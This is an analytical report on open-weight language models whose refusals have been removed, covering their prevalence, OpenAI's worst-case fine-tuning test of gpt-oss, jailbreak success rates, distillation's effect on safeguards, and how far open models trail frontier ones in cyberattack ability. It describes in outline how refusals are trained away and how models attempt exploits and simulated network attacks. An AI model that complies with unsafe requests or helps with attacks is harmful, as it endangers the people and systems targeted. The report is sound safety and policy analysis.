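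The copies make the models hard to remove. An account that had posted 936 of them has disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remain, much as LLaMA stayed available after Meta's takedown requests. Altering a model has also become easier. Users published about 89 originals a month until a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterward.

Garcia and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that found similar totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) profiled 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Lin and colleagues (2025) identified about 11,000 altered models using a different method.

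These are counts of published files, which are weak evidence of how many people use them. In the 10a Labs study, an AI model sorted the search results and no person checked its accuracy, so the totals could be too high or too low. Many of the altered models are small, and about 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi website describes the company's strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as "3T-class", or roughly 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes. Anyone who wants an altered version of a model that large has to own or rent a server full of specialised chips, which a criminal group could afford but most hobbyists could not.

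### What people use them for

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend an altered model. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could be used for good or harm. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, which GitHub users give to projects they like. That is an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

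Security researchers have good reasons to want an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Hosted models block some legitimate work, such as analysing malware, and OpenAI and Anthropic generally accept only organisations into their tiers for offensive testing. An independent researcher can run an altered model without applying to anyone. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that some material, including code, logs and vulnerability reports, can't easily be sent to an outside company. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff began their investigation with open models. But an organisation that runs its own model has to supply its own logging, monitoring and access controls.

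Many defenders may not need a version with its refusals removed. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this open-weight Chinese model, unmodified, refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. It did refuse most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but honest researchers have little reason to make such requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

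Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a new model refuses unsafe requests, but that figure is of little use once someone has trained the model to stop refusing. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using expert material and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI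 published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the resulting models.

The team compared these models with three open-weight ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

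| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the refusals were gone | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | No better on any test |
| Against open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by small margins | Not compared |

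On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human expert baseline.

The original model had never refused cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals didn't help there. It failed mostly through general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Repeated attempts could partly make up for these weaknesses, and the team estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some open-source code, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

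According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered models did not reach High in either field. That conclusion contributed to the decision to release the gpt-oss models.

The test was much more informative than a refusal rate, but it had weaknesses, several of them acknowledged in the paper. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did. Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. The training sets were small, the model had only basic tools, and the hacking puzzles included no unknown flaws in real software. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better training methods, and may then exceed the worst case estimated in 2025.

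Another problem is that OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by how much it added to what other open models could already do. If every developer does this, each release can look harmless compared with the previous one even as the series reaches a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

Another safeguard, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, might survive an attacker's changes. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, so halving the data evidently wasn't enough.

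### How long a tier can protect a capability

A tier keeps a capability from the public only until someone publishes a model that has it. Evaluators estimate this time by looking for the date when the best hosted models first scored as well as a new open one. CAISI uses a scale like chess ratings, which covers both models and tasks. A model with rating A solves a task of difficulty D with probability

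1 / (1 + 10^((D − A) / 400))

In spring 2026 CAISI rated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that the measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the frontier depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked level with models only two months old. AISI found it five months behind on short security tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for such work.

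*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate of the gap, as does *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models more generally.

| Source | Open-weight models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
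| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Open models quickly overtake one another. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro had taken its place by April, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on security tests in July.

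The number of months by which open models trail closed ones doesn't show how much damage the newest open model could do. In OpenAI's 2025 test, gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero in simulated networks unless they received hints. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. It didn't run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

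In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and that model matched the jump at least partly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) bases its comparison on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to approved users in June, so on this evidence the access tier kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and such networks don't test everything Mythos 5 can do.

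For someone without approved access, the gap may be smaller still. The evaluators tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. With those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completes almost no advanced attack requests, and Fable routes them to Opus. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. An unapproved user, whether well-intentioned or not, may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger hosted one.

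Attackers can also use open models to exploit flaws that defenders fix during their head start. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and users remain vulnerable until they receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six recent versions of Firefox with about $1,000 of computing. Early access helps defenders find such flaws sooner, but they also need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

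The evidence on biology is thinner and older. In the SecureBio tests, the altered gpt-oss roughly equalled o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable system in biology, since OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of its ability to help make a weapon. The cybersecurity lag is a poor estimate of the lag in biology because the two fields need different knowledge.

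### Copied without safeguards, or trained with weaker ones

Anthropic predicts that illicit copies of a model will lose the original's safeguards. This is clearly right for classifiers and account monitoring, but it is harder to tell whether copies will lose trained refusals. A copy can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals, but people who copy models mostly want help with programming and reasoning, so the answers they collect may include few refusals. If 100 of a million copied answers are refusals, they make up only 0.01% of the training examples.

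Copying can also weaken refusals that a student already has. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This supports part of Anthropic's argument, but the experiment tested further training in general, not whether refusals pass from a teacher to a student. The student's developer can also add its own refusals after copying. If a finished model has weak safeguards, copying may have weakened them, or the developer may have made little effort to train them.

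CAISI's evaluations show that several Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, but not why.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%; American models answered 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones |
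| Kimi K3 | Exploit development and a simulated attack | Safeguards did not prevent either |

The most striking figures are those on DeepSeek, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published in September 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, among the four American models in that evaluation. An open-weight model therefore doesn't necessarily have weak refusals, at least before someone alters its weights.

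The GLM-5.2 results don't fit well with the idea that distillation simply removes a model's safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a distilled model still refused most malicious cybersecurity requests, either because it learned to from the original models or because Z.ai trained it to. CAISI's comparison also favours the American models because it left their classifiers on. Part of the difference may come from those classifiers, which distillation could not have copied.

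In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The results look worse than CAISI's for the earlier model, but the tests differed and the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, so the results don't show that Z.ai weakened its refusals between versions. Even a large drop in refusals would not show whether copying had caused it.

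To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same student model three times, once on all the teacher's answers, once on the same answers without the refusals, and once on data from a source unrelated to the teacher, while keeping the developer's own safety training the same. CAISI tested finished products, whose developers differ in their data, their aims and the effort they put into safety. Its results support describing the models as trained with weaker safeguards. Copying a teacher model without its safeguards is a plausible cause, but CAISI's tests can't establish it.

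A model's safeguards might also limit the abilities of models distilled from it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits. This would fit the argument by Shah and colleagues that a copy can't learn from answers the original never gave. But Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. If distillation had limited Kimi K3, further training may have overcome much of that limit within three months.

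Whether refusals survive distillation makes little difference to determined attackers. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Refusals that survive would mostly restrain casual users and customers of the developer's hosted service.

### The case for releasing weights

AISI, which measures these risks, also lists substantial benefits of open-weight models. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a specialised task, and pay only for computing. A provider also can't withdraw the model from them, as Anthropic had to do with Fable in June. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to the weights.

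Open models can be much cheaper too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. The low price helps volunteers who maintain open-source software as well as criminals, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

The wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 led Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, to re-examine his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He guessed that software repair had sped up as well, with more people and money going into it, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. That is possible, but teams would also be overstretched if attackers were gaining ground.

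These benefits make a strong case for publishing most models. The case is weakest for a model that can carry out serious attacks, because a developer can't recall the copies if it discovers a problem after release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes tested the model and reported that its safeguards did not stop offensive work. That left Moonshot four days to strengthen the refusals or postpone the release, and anyone who downloaded the weights could still have removed the stronger refusals with further training.
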